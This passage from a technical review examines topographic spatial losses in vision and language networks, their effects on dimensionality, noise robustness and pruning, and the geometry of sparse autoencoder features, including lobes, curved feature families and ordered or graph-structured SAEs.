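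Deb and colleagues also fine-tuned the NanoGPT models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Validation loss on Shakespeare's text fell by about 0.36 in the ordinary model and by 0.40 to 0.42 in the topographic ones. They regard this as an advantage of TopoLoss, but a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve.

### Effective dimensionality

A layer with 121 units can vary in 121 directions, but most of its variation may lie along only a few of them. Effective dimensionality estimates how many directions matter. It uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the activations' covariance matrix, each of which is the variance along one direction:

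ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r. When the units are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the effective dimensionality is 2²/2 = 2. When the correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the effective dimensionality is 2²/3.28, or about 1.22.

For N units with equal variances, the formula becomes N/(1 + (N − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation over all pairs. With 121 units, the result is 121 if q is 0, 55 if q is 0.01, and 9.3 if q is 0.1. Weak correlations therefore reduce the result greatly if enough pairs of units have them.

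Reordering the units doesn't change the eigenvalues of their response covariance matrix, so if a spatial loss lowers the effective dimensionality, it has changed the responses themselves and not just which unit has which response.

In the TopoLoss networks, effective dimensionality fell as smoothness rose, with a correlation of −0.85 for vision models and −0.96 for language models. Smoothness is the difference between the highest and lowest points on a curve of response correlation against distance. Effective dimensionality did not correlate significantly with task performance (0.64 for vision and 0.37 for language). Deb and colleagues conclude that topography, rather than poor performance, reduces dimensionality.

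Judging by the published p-values, these correlations rest on only about nine vision models and seven language models, fewer than the researchers trained. With nine models, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.92, so a strong relation with accuracy remains possible. Deb and colleagues found a significant difference between the correlations for smoothness and accuracy, but in vision models the two have opposite signs. The difference between their sizes alone, 0.85 and 0.64, is not significant by the standard test, though the evidence for language models is stronger.

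A weak spatial loss can raise dimensionality instead of lowering it. On a separate collection of web text, GPT-Neo's effective dimensionality rose when the TopoLoss weight increased from 0 to 1, and fell only at weights of 5 and above.

### Noise in the weights and in the images

Truong and Hasson's *Beyond topography* (2025 preprint, revised 2026) tests whether topographic networks tolerate noise better. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The last layer before the output had 121 units on an 11 × 11 sheet. One spatial loss penalized differences between the incoming weights of adjacent units, and another penalized low correlations between their activations. For each dataset, they trained ten networks per loss at each of six strengths, plus ten controls without a spatial loss.

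The constraints reduced accuracy by at most about 2% on CIFAR-10, and some weakly constrained networks did slightly better than the controls on MNIST. Truong and Hasson also added random noise to the weights between the sheet and the output, repeating each test 100 times. On MNIST, accuracy fell by up to 5% in the weight-similarity networks and by up to 20% in the activation-similarity networks. The weight-similarity networks also did better than the unconstrained ones on both datasets.

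When they added noise to the test images, however, activation similarity tended to give the smallest drop in accuracy. The preprint, *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, had found that weight similarity was generally better on noisy digits. Its activation-similarity networks also had negative values of Moran's I, while those in the revision have positive ones, so the training or the analysis probably changed between the two. The ranking under image noise is therefore less certain than the ranking under weight noise, which is the same in both versions. In the revision, activations still vary more under weight similarity on photographs, but no longer on MNIST.

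Truong and Hasson also tested a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-34. They inserted a layer of 256 units on a 16 × 16 sheet and fine-tuned the whole network on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained five networks in each condition, with spatial loss weights of 0.3 and 1.

| Measure | Control | Activation, 0.3 | Activation, 1 | Weight, 0.3 | Weight, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
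| Images that no attack changed | 25% | 29% | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| The same, after rescaling each image's activations | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |

Accuracy was practically the same in all five conditions, but the topographic networks needed more training, reaching their lowest validation loss after 34 to 43 passes through the data on average, compared with 28 for the control. Weight similarity again gave the best protection against noise in the output weights, while activation similarity was close to the control. Both constraints helped against two kinds of image noise and a mask over the centre of the image, but neither helped against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The control was the most robust at four of the five levels of this noise.

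The attacks in the table use the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Truong and Hasson tried six sizes of change on 100 typical images. Twice as many images resisted every attack under the stronger weight constraint as in the control. But when an attack succeeded, the change it needed was about the same size in every condition. The method also takes only one step, and networks that resist it can still fail against attacks that take many smaller steps, so these results are limited evidence of general robustness. A separate attack with synthetic images succeeded at least 96% of the time in every condition.

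### When low dimensionality is misleading

Effective dimensionality can be a misleading guide to how well a network distinguishes classes. In ResNet-34, it fell from 53 to about 1 with activation similarity, yet the network still distinguished 100 classes almost as well as the control.

Truong and Hasson found that the units shared a strong common signal that made them all more active for some images than for others. Suppose two units have activations of (10, 11) for a faint picture of a cat, (100, 110) for a vivid cat, (11, 10) for a faint dog and (110, 100) for a vivid dog. Their correlation is 0.99, so nearly all the variance lies in one direction. But the classes can still be told apart, because the second unit is more active for cats and the first is more active for dogs.

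Scaling each image's activation vector to the same length, which removes differences in overall strength, raised the effective dimensionality of the activation-similarity networks to 49 and 44, close to the control's. Passing the rescaled vectors to the trained classifier lowered accuracy by only about 2%, so the common signal contributed little to classification.

The common signal is a shortcut because it makes neighbours similar by making nearly all units similar, so the sheet has no separate groups of related units. The relative losses in TDANN and TopoLM discourage this shortcut.

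Rescaling made little difference under weight similarity, so the reduction in dimensionality there was real. The reduction in the TopoLoss networks is plausibly real too, because TopoLoss also acts on weights, but Deb and colleagues did not report a rescaling check. Lower dimensionality isn't necessary for robustness, since some of the CIFAR-10 networks were more robust than the controls and had a higher effective dimensionality.

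### Pruning and merging neighbours

If neighbouring units are similar, a network may need fewer distinct weights. Deb and colleagues tested this by pruning, setting up to 80% of a network's weights to zero, starting with the smallest. The topographic versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo lost less performance than the ordinary ones, which suggests that more of the topographic networks' weights were unimportant. Pruning saves memory only if the software stores the zeros efficiently.

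Downsampling removes parameters directly by shrinking the sheet of weights so that each group of neighbouring units shares one set of incoming weights. The layer computes one result per group, copies it to every position in the group and adds each unit's own constant.

Merging adjacent units by averaging their weights works only if the units in each group are already similar. Suppose two units have weights of 0.9 and 1.1 for the same input. If both use the average, 1, then for an input of 3 both units output 3 instead of 2.7 and 3.3. If the weights are 1 and −1, the average is 0, and both units output 0 instead of 3 and −3.

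Removing 80% of the weights in GPT-Neo's topographic layers reduced the model from about 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, a saving of only 19% because those layers hold less than a quarter of the model's parameters. The models still performed well, especially those with the strongest TopoLoss. In NanoGPT too, a TopoLoss weight of 50 gave much better results after downsampling than lower weights or no spatial loss. The TopoNets project page reports no significant drop in performance for NanoGPT models that kept only 20% of the parameters in these layers. In convolutional networks, the method reduces accuracy to zero.

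This comparison gives the topographic models a large advantage. The blurring step in TopoLoss shrinks each sheet of weights by a factor of 3 in both directions. Removing 80% of the weights shrinks the sheet by a factor of about 2.2 in both directions, so training has prepared the model for almost exactly this operation. In an ordinary model, merging neighbours combines unrelated units. A fairer baseline would first place similar units of the ordinary model next to each other, or use a compression method that doesn't depend on their order.

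Truong and Hasson point out that high correlations alone are not a safe basis for choosing which units to merge. In the example with cats and dogs, replacing both units with their average would keep only the strength of the picture and lose the information that distinguishes cats from dogs.

### Redundancy as a cost or a benefit

Other researchers try to make units less alike. Truong and Hasson cite Barlow Twins, which trains a network to respond similarly to an image and a distorted copy of it while penalizing correlations between units. Reducing these correlations improved classification. Other studies in their review improved accuracy by penalizing similarity between units' incoming weights or between convolutional filters.

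Some methods penalize correlations between units because a duplicate unit takes up space that a new feature could use. Barlow Twins also needs this penalty because the network could otherwise learn to respond similarly to two distorted versions of an image by having many units carry the same information. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the effect of milder correlations between neighbours in a network that learns from labels.

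Duplicate units can help when the weights are noisy, but this depends on how large the next layer's weights are. Suppose one unit carries a signal of 1 through a weight of 1, and random noise of 0.1 disturbs the weight. The error is 10% of the signal. If nine identical units each have a weight of 1, the total signal is 9, while the independent errors add up to 0.1 × √9 = 0.3, or about 3% of the signal. But if each weight shrinks to 1/9 to keep the total signal at 1, and the noise on each weight stays at 0.1, the error is still 0.3, or 30% of the signal.

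A strong common signal makes this worse, because the noise in every weight multiplies that signal. This may be why activation similarity did so badly under weight noise on MNIST. Averaging identical units does not reduce the effect of image noise, because they all receive the same errors. The better results on noisy images must therefore have another cause, perhaps a general regularizing effect of the spatial loss.

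Whether redundancy reduces accuracy probably also depends on a layer's spare capacity. The control version of the ResNet-34 layer had 256 units but an effective dimensionality of only 53, so weight similarity could make neighbours more alike without harming classification. A language model that represents more features than it has units would have less spare capacity, which may be one reason TopoLM predicted text less accurately than its control.

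### The largest topographic models

The language models trained from scratch with a spatial loss so far are small by current standards. TopoLM and the TopoLoss models each have about 125 million parameters. Training TopoLM took five days on four GPUs.

Topo-Omni appears to be the largest topographic model so far. AlKhamissi and colleagues built it from a pretrained model with a nominal size of 3 billion parameters. Because that model was already capable, Topo-Omni's good performance does not show that a model of this size could learn equally well with a spatial loss from the start.

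The little evidence on scaling concerns the amount of training data. Deb and colleagues trained NanoGPT on between 1 and 10 billion tokens and found that the gap between the topographic and ordinary models did not seem to grow. They expect no difficulty applying TopoLoss to larger architectures, but they kept model size fixed in this experiment. A direct test of the effect of model size would be to train topographic and ordinary language models from scratch at several sizes and measure how the gap in validation loss changes.

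## Neighbourhoods among the features of language models

The methods described so far give each unit a position on a sheet. The features of a language model have no such positions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assigns each feature a decoder direction, and the angle between two directions can serve as the distance between their features. Ordinary SAE training has no term that rewards small angles between related features, so any neighbourhoods among them must have another cause.

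Researchers usually report the cosine similarity of two decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ instead of the angle itself:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, so two random directions in it typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Even the nearest of 16,000 random directions to a given one would have a similarity of only about 0.08. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore good evidence of some relation, although the directions are still 73° apart.

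The numbering of entries in an SAE is arbitrary, for the same reason as the numbering of units in a hidden layer. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that even where theory guarantees a single correct dictionary, it does not fix the order of the entries.

### Lobes of features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, an average of 41 of them active per token, for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b at layer 12. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, using at most 1,024 tokens from each, and divided these into blocks of 256 tokens. A feature counted as active in a block if its activation exceeded 1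 there. Blocks this long link features that share a topic, even if the features are never active on the same word.

For each pair of features, Li and colleagues computed the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b)).

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks where both features are active, m₀₀ the number where neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers where only one is. N is the total number of blocks, and a and b are the numbers of blocks where the first and second features, respectively, are active. In each of the table's three cases, there are 1,000 blocks and each feature is active in 100 of them.

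| Both active | Only one active | Neither active | Share of blocks where they agree | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 + 40 | 860 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 90 + 90 | 810 | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 100 + 100 | 800 | 80% | −0.11 |

In every row, the two features agree on at least 80% of the blocks because both are usually inactive. Phi is more informative than the rate of agreement because it is zero when the features are independent. It also matched the geometry best of the five measures that Li and colleagues tried.

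They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the phi values as link strengths in a network and divides the features where the links are weak. They called the clusters lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

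The clustering used no information about directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether the lobes also occupy separate regions of activation space. They clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and compared the two clusterings with adjusted mutual information. This score is 1 if two clusterings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the scores for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features held out from training. The classifier beat those trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

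These numbers measure how certain the relation is, not how strong. With 16,000 features in three equal clusters, shuffled labels would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00008. A result 954 standard deviations above chance would then be a score of about 0.08, meaning the clusterings agree on roughly 53% of the features, compared with 33% by chance. The exact figures depend on the number and sizes of the clusters. The classifier may have done much better, because it can use any pattern in the directions, including one that doesn't form compact clusters.

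The published pictures of the lobes are t-SNE plots, which are designed to keep near neighbours together in two dimensions but can distort larger distances and gaps. They therefore do not reliably show the lobes' sizes or the distances between them. Both tests used the full directions, so this distortion cannot explain their results.

### What the random baselines leave open

The baselines with shuffled labels and random directions rule out coincidence. But neither involves training an SAE, so the SAE, rather than the language model, could have created part of the pattern.

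Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found that the design of the SAE affects the angles between entries. They trained several versions on activations from Pythia-160M, another small language model. When the encoder and decoder had to share the same unit-length directions and had no biases, entries that were often strongly active together became almost perpendicular. When the encoder had its own directions, such pairs tended to have positive similarities. The SAE that Li and colleagues studied also has a separate encoder, which may have contributed to the lobes. This is at most a partial explanation, because Costa and Tolooshams measured joint activity on the same token, while Li and colleagues measured it over 256 tokens.

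The random directions were also spread evenly, whereas the real ones vary much more along some axes than others. Li and colleagues found that this variation falls off roughly as a power law from the most variable axis to the least, most steeply in the middle layers. A stricter baseline would use random directions that match the real ones in how much they vary along each axis. Repeating the analysis with several SAE designs and with an untrained copy of the language model would be even more informative.

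Some clusters may be artefacts, because features whose contributions mostly cancel could form a tight geometric group without representing related concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such clusters of decoder directions in SAEs for nine language models. It measures cancellation as the sum of the contributions' squared lengths divided by the squared length of their sum. For example, contributions of (10, 1) and (−10, 0) have a ratio of (101 + 100)/1 = 201. The clusters had ratios from 1.9 to 457, depending on the model, while random sets of features had ratios just below 1.

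Two features with a small angle between them also do not necessarily interact. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference of two features as the product of their cosine similarity, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two features with a similarity of 0.8 have an interference of 0 if they are never active together, while two with a similarity of 0.1 have an interference of 0.08 if they are active together on 20% of inputs with an average product of 4. In their experiments, the overall overlap between feature directions rose during training while the effective interference fell from an early peak.

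### Parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for structure on a finer scale. If a single direction leads from a country to its capital, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the two steps differ in length. To find such shapes, they clustered the differences between pairs of decoder directions, since pairs with the same relation should have similar differences. They found mostly noise.

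To find out why, they examined the model's early activations for pairs of words with known relations. The largest source of variation was word length, which is unrelated to meaning. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for countries and 1 for capitals, and another counts letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is (1, −1), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7). These steps have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but they would be identical without the letter count.

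Li and colleagues removed such distractor directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate the relations. The parallelograms and trapezoids then became much clearer. However, these shapes consist of activations, so they do not show that SAE features form parallelograms. The analysis also uses the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some improvement is almost inevitable. A test on word pairs that were not used to choose the directions would show how much of the improvement is real.

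### Why related features lie close together

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which arranged five independent features in a pentagon, seem to predict the opposite of neighbourhoods, because overlap between unrelated features only adds noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that correlated features behave differently. In an autoencoder that represents feature i by the vector wᵢ, the reconstruction of that feature is

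f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. If feature j usually accompanies feature i, a positive dot product turns the interference into evidence that feature i is present.

In a small example, the words "December" and "Christmas" have to share a single dimension, with no biases. They can point in the same direction, with a weight of 0.71 each, or in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1.

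| | Both words present | Only "December" present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Reconstruction with weights 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Reconstruction with weights 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If the directions for two words point the same way, the reconstruction is exact when both words are present, because each supplies half of the other's reconstruction. When only one is present, the squared error is 0.5. If the directions are opposite, the reconstruction is exact when the words appear separately, but both words are lost when they appear together, which gives a squared error of 2. The same-way arrangement therefore has the lower average error if more than a fifth of the texts with at least one of the words contain both. Its squared weights also add up to 1 instead of 2, so weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, favours it.

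Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features in a cycle, each correlated with those near it. Autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own dimension, so neighbourhoods are partly a result of having too few dimensions.

They then trained autoencoders on real text, to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of that word. This clustering resembles topographic independent component analysis, which also places patterns near each other if they tend to be active together,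 but the autoencoders were not trained to produce a layout.

An advantage of the experiment is that the true features are known, because they are words. A language model has to predict text as well as store it, and its features are more varied, so the same mechanism may explain only some of its neighbourhoods.

### Circles with different causes

Engels and colleagues had earlier found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Co-occurrence can explain the circle of months. In the Wikipedia text, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the months also formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" lined up with the months they appear alongside.

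But circles also appear in networks trained on modular addition, where the numbers have no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues explain that these networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because they use these values to calculate. To test the idea on another task, they trained a network to give the relative positions of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network could not learn from co-occurrence which were close. It still developed a map, from which a linear probe almost perfectly predicted the coordinates of held-out cities.

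The network also used this map. Removing it from the cities' representations reduced accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else reduced it only to 93%. Features can therefore be neighbours either because they occur together or because they have similar values of some quantity the network needs, and the angles between them are not enough to tell which.

### Many entries on one curved surface

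A single SAE entry cannot represent a circle or other curved family of features, because each entry is one direction. Activations cannot be negative, so covering a circle takes at least three entries, and a simple solution uses four, pointing right, up, left and down. An SAE can also tile the circle with many entries that each respond to a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of different sizes on points of a circle and found that adding entries kept reducing the loss slightly.

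This is because training penalizes the sum of the activations. The table shows this sum for evenly spaced entries that exactly reconstruct a circle of radius 1.

| Entries | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Adding entries for the same family of features soon brings only small gains, but if the family is very common, those gains can still exceed the gain from representing a rare feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single common family took up most of the entries. In such a case, making an SAE larger would add ever finer pieces of familiar concepts and few new concepts.

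It is unclear whether runaway tiling happens in practice. On some hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, SAEs continued tiling for thousands of entries. When the distance varied, as it does if a concept can be faint or strong, the SAEs gained little from having more than about two entries per dimension. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the best argument against runaway tiling.

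Heavy tiling would also give many entries a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1, but SAEs for Gemma-2-2b have few such entries. Some of these SAEs have 10 to 100 entries with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues checked, those neighbours were never active. SAEs for the image classifier InceptionV1 have more such pairs, although these may be duplicates.

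In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 19 they found curved families for ages, temperatures, colours and days. When they moved the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses the curve.

They then trained five types of SAE on this layer. None captured the families with compact groups of entries. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of entries was well above the number of dimensions a family occupies. The entries mostly covered limited, overlapping regions, a state Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. In the family of years, some entries responded to the final digit, peaking every ten years, and others to the decade. Dilution is much milder than the runaway tiling in the simulation, but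 it still divides a concept among many entries.

#### Angles can miss a family

Entries in the same family can point in different directions. Of the four entries that cover a circle, right and up are perpendicular, and right and left are opposite. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three families. The two best measures were based on activity. One was the probability that an entry is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of entries is linked after allowing for how often each is active and for indirect links through other entries.

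Strong negative links matter here as well as positive ones. Entries that tile a curve rarely fire together, because each starts firing where another stops. Nine entries are a small test, but the circle example supports the same point without data. A search for neighbourhoods by angle will find some families and miss others.

Where features cluster by angle, a cluster may contain several entries for one low-dimensional family. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, clustered the decoder directions of published SAEs and counted the dimensions needed for 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 entries per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. These ratios are partly due to the 80% threshold, since equally spaced directions with no shared family would give between 1.25 and 1.5. The evidence from Mistral-7B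 is therefore rather weak.

#### Single entries as concepts

If a family of features is spread over many entries, a single entry may represent only part of a concept. An entry labelled "1990s", for example, may be only part of the model's representation of time, and deleting it may leave most of that representation intact. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several known problems with SAEs. Steering is unreliable because increasing one entry can push the activations off the curve instead of along it. An automatic description of one entry can also mislead, because only the group has a clear meaning.

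It could also explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features. For example, one run might cover a circle with four entries pointing right, up, left and down, while another uses the four diagonals. Both reconstruct the circle exactly, but each entry's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. The runs therefore seem to disagree when compared entry by entry, even though their entries span the same plane.

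The evidence for curved families comes mostly from concepts with a natural order or scale, such as dates and temperatures. An entry for a particular person or programming language may still be a reasonable unit of analysis.

### SAEs with built-in structure

Some researchers build relations between entries into the SAE instead of looking for them afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced. It trains nested groups of entries, each of which reconstructs the activations on its own. With groups of 128, 1,024 and 4,096 entries, for example, the first 128 are trained to reconstruct the activations as well as possible without the rest. General features, such as one for punctuation, therefore tend to come before specific ones, such as one for commas, but the order within each group is arbitrary.

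Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE removes this remaining freedom by making every entry the end of a group. Its loss is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors from using only the first entry, the first two, the first three and so on. Entry 17 comes before entry 18 because it is more useful for reconstruction, but the two may represent unrelated concepts, so the order is not topographic.

To compare two runs, Wang and colleagues find the best pairing of their entries. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, and orderedness is the rank correlation between their positions. If two SAEs have the same four features in the same order, except that the first two are swapped, stability is 1 and orderedness is 0.8. The table shows results for artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions.

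| SAE | Stability between runs | Similarity to true features | Agreement with true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE does best on every measure, but these data suit it unusually well because some features are far more common than others, which gives them a true order. Its low error surprised Wang and colleagues, who ran another artificial test. In that test, its features were about as consistent as those of the best alternatives and better ordered, but its reconstruction was worse.

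The results for Gemma-2-2b are also mixed. The ordered SAE's orderedness between runs reached almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups. Its early entries were more stable than those of the Matryoshka versions, but its later entries were less stable, enough to make it less stable over all 4,096 entries. It also reconstructed activations slightly less well.

The later entries may have received too little training. In further tests on Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs that started from the same random values but trained on different texts had an orderedness close to 1. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the later entries hardly moved from their starting points. High agreement between runs with the same starting values is therefore not good evidence that both found real features.

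#### Graphs of general and specific features

Instead of an order, the adaptive graph SAE links specific features to more general ones. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, introduced it because earlier structured SAEs allow each feature at most one parent. Theirs allows none, one or several. It accepts a set of parents for a feature only under these conditions:

- The parents are all active in most cases where the feature is active.
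- Their combined contribution resembles the feature's contribution more closely than that of any smaller set or any other set of the same size.
- The feature improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve.

Training then alternates between choosing parents and adjusting the features to fit the graph. In one example from Gemma-2-2b, a feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which represent appeal courts, words like "appeal" and the parties to a case. All three parents were active in 91% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 99% of the cases where all three parents were. No single parent predicted the feature nearly as well. But about 65% of the features in the graph have neither parents nor children. Another 18% have one parent, 5% have several, and the rest have children but no parents.

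The graph made little difference to reconstruction. The adaptive graph SAE explained 67.0% of the variance in the activations, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary SAE and 68.0% for a Matryoshka SAE. The graph reduced absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a more general one, so that an entry for words beginning with "a" fails to activate on "apple". The absorption score was 9 for the graph version, 13 for the Matryoshka SAE and 51 for the ordinary one. Removing the graph version's leading entry for a word's first letter also changed the model's output 21% more than removing the equivalent entry in the ordinary SAE, which suggests that the graph version's entry captured more of the concept.

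Shen and colleagues report that 70% of the graph's links passed three checks on new data, compared with 41% for a graph fitted to an ordinary SAE afterwards. Two of these checks closely resemble the method's criteria for choosing links, which gives it an advantage. In the third, more independent check, a language model that was not told which method had produced each link rated 75% to 77% of the method's links as meaningful, compared with 58% to 69% for the graph fitted afterwards.

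In the last round of training, only about 3% of the graph changed, so the links had nearly settled within that run. Another run could produce different entries, and therefore a different graph, if several sets of entries can represent the same curved family.

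## Whether a spatial layout makes networks easier to interpret

Several groups that build topographic networks expect them to be easier to interpret. This could mean that a person looking at the sheet notices structure they would miss in a list of units. It could also mean that single units respond to fewer concepts, or that a program finds smaller or more accurate circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce the network's behaviour on one task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark.

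These claims need different tests. Testing whether a map helps people would mean comparing readers who see the real map with readers who see the same units in shuffled positions. Testing whether it helps a program would mean comparing the circuits found in topographic and ordinary networks of equal accuracy. A single unit's selectivity doesn't depend on its position, so the spatial constraint can improve it only by changing what the unit responds to.

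### What people can read from a map

To interpret the layout of their 16-layer language model, Topoformer, Binhuraib and colleagues gave it eight sets of 76 sentences, each set contrasting two conditions. They coloured each unit in the last layer by how reliably it responded more strongly to one condition than the other. Contrasting sentences about animate and inanimate things produced clear patches, as did contrasting concrete and abstract sentences, and the patches differed between contrasts. Sentence pairs that differed in a single word, for example in whether the verb agreed with its subject, produced only weak patterns.

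Such pictures can exaggerate the differences, because the colours show statistical significance, not effect size. The average activity across the sheet was nearly the same for animate and inanimate sentences, and the patches reflected small deviations from this shared pattern. Ordinary transformers have the same overlap. Binhuraib and colleagues found the map useful for displaying selectivity, but they write that its dimensions "were not easily interpreted" and that polysemantic units remain a problem. They also chose the contrasts in advance, so they were using the map to locate known distinctions, which is easier than discovering unknown ones.

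### A test on vision transformers

Ranka and colleagues tested single units, SAE features and causal effects in the same networks. They trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on about 127,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The spatial loss penalized differences between the weights of neighbouring units in the attention output layer of each of the 12 blocks. They trained three networks with each loss weight (0, 0.1 and 1).

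They measured causal effects with activation patching. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units most active for that class. They copied these units' activations from an image of the class into the network's run on an image of another class, and recorded how much the output scores changed. They then divided this change by the effect of patching 16 random units.

| Measure | No spatial loss | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
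|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Mean distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Average selectivity of units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active SAE entries per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Principal components needed for 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

Ranka and colleagues conclude that the spatial loss concentrates causal influence in local clusters without making single units more selective. The claim about single units is well supported. Average selectivity hardly changed, and the share of units with a selectivity above 0.5 rose only from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one to three units in a layer of 384. However, they measured selectivity only for the 100 classes, so they could have missed units that became more selective for a texture or a part of an object.

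The evidence for local clusters is much weaker, because Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activation, not by position. The mean distance between units would be about 2.1 in a solid 4 × 4 patch and is about 10.6 for random units on this sheet. Even under the strongest loss, the mean distance between the chosen units had fallen only 8% of the way from the random value to that of a solid patch. At a loss weight of 0.1, more than half of the total rise in the patching effect had already occurred, although the chosen units were no closer together than random ones. Something other than proximity therefore probably accounts for much of the effect.

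One possible explanation is the strength of the activations. Patching usually changes a highly active unit's value more than a random unit's, so the ratio is above 1 even in ordinary networks. It would rise further if the spatial loss made the top units more active compared with the rest, and the comparison with random units cannot rule this out. Ranka and colleagues also describe the units as sufficient to produce the class, but the measure counts changes in either direction, so it shows only that the units are influential.

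The reported p-value for the increase from 1.68 to 2.79 is below 0.0001, but it was calculated as if 60 class-network combinations were independent, when they come from only three networks per condition. A test on the network averages gave p = 0.082. That test seems to be from an earlier measurement with a single class, in which the three ratios were 3.77, 2.36 and 2.22. With 20 classes, the averages were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, which are more consistent and all well above the baseline mean. The increase is therefore probably real for ViT-S. It did not carry over to a smaller, four-layer transformer, where the ratio was 1.19 without the loss, 1.42 at a weight of 0.1 and 1.12 at a weight of 1, with one network per setting.

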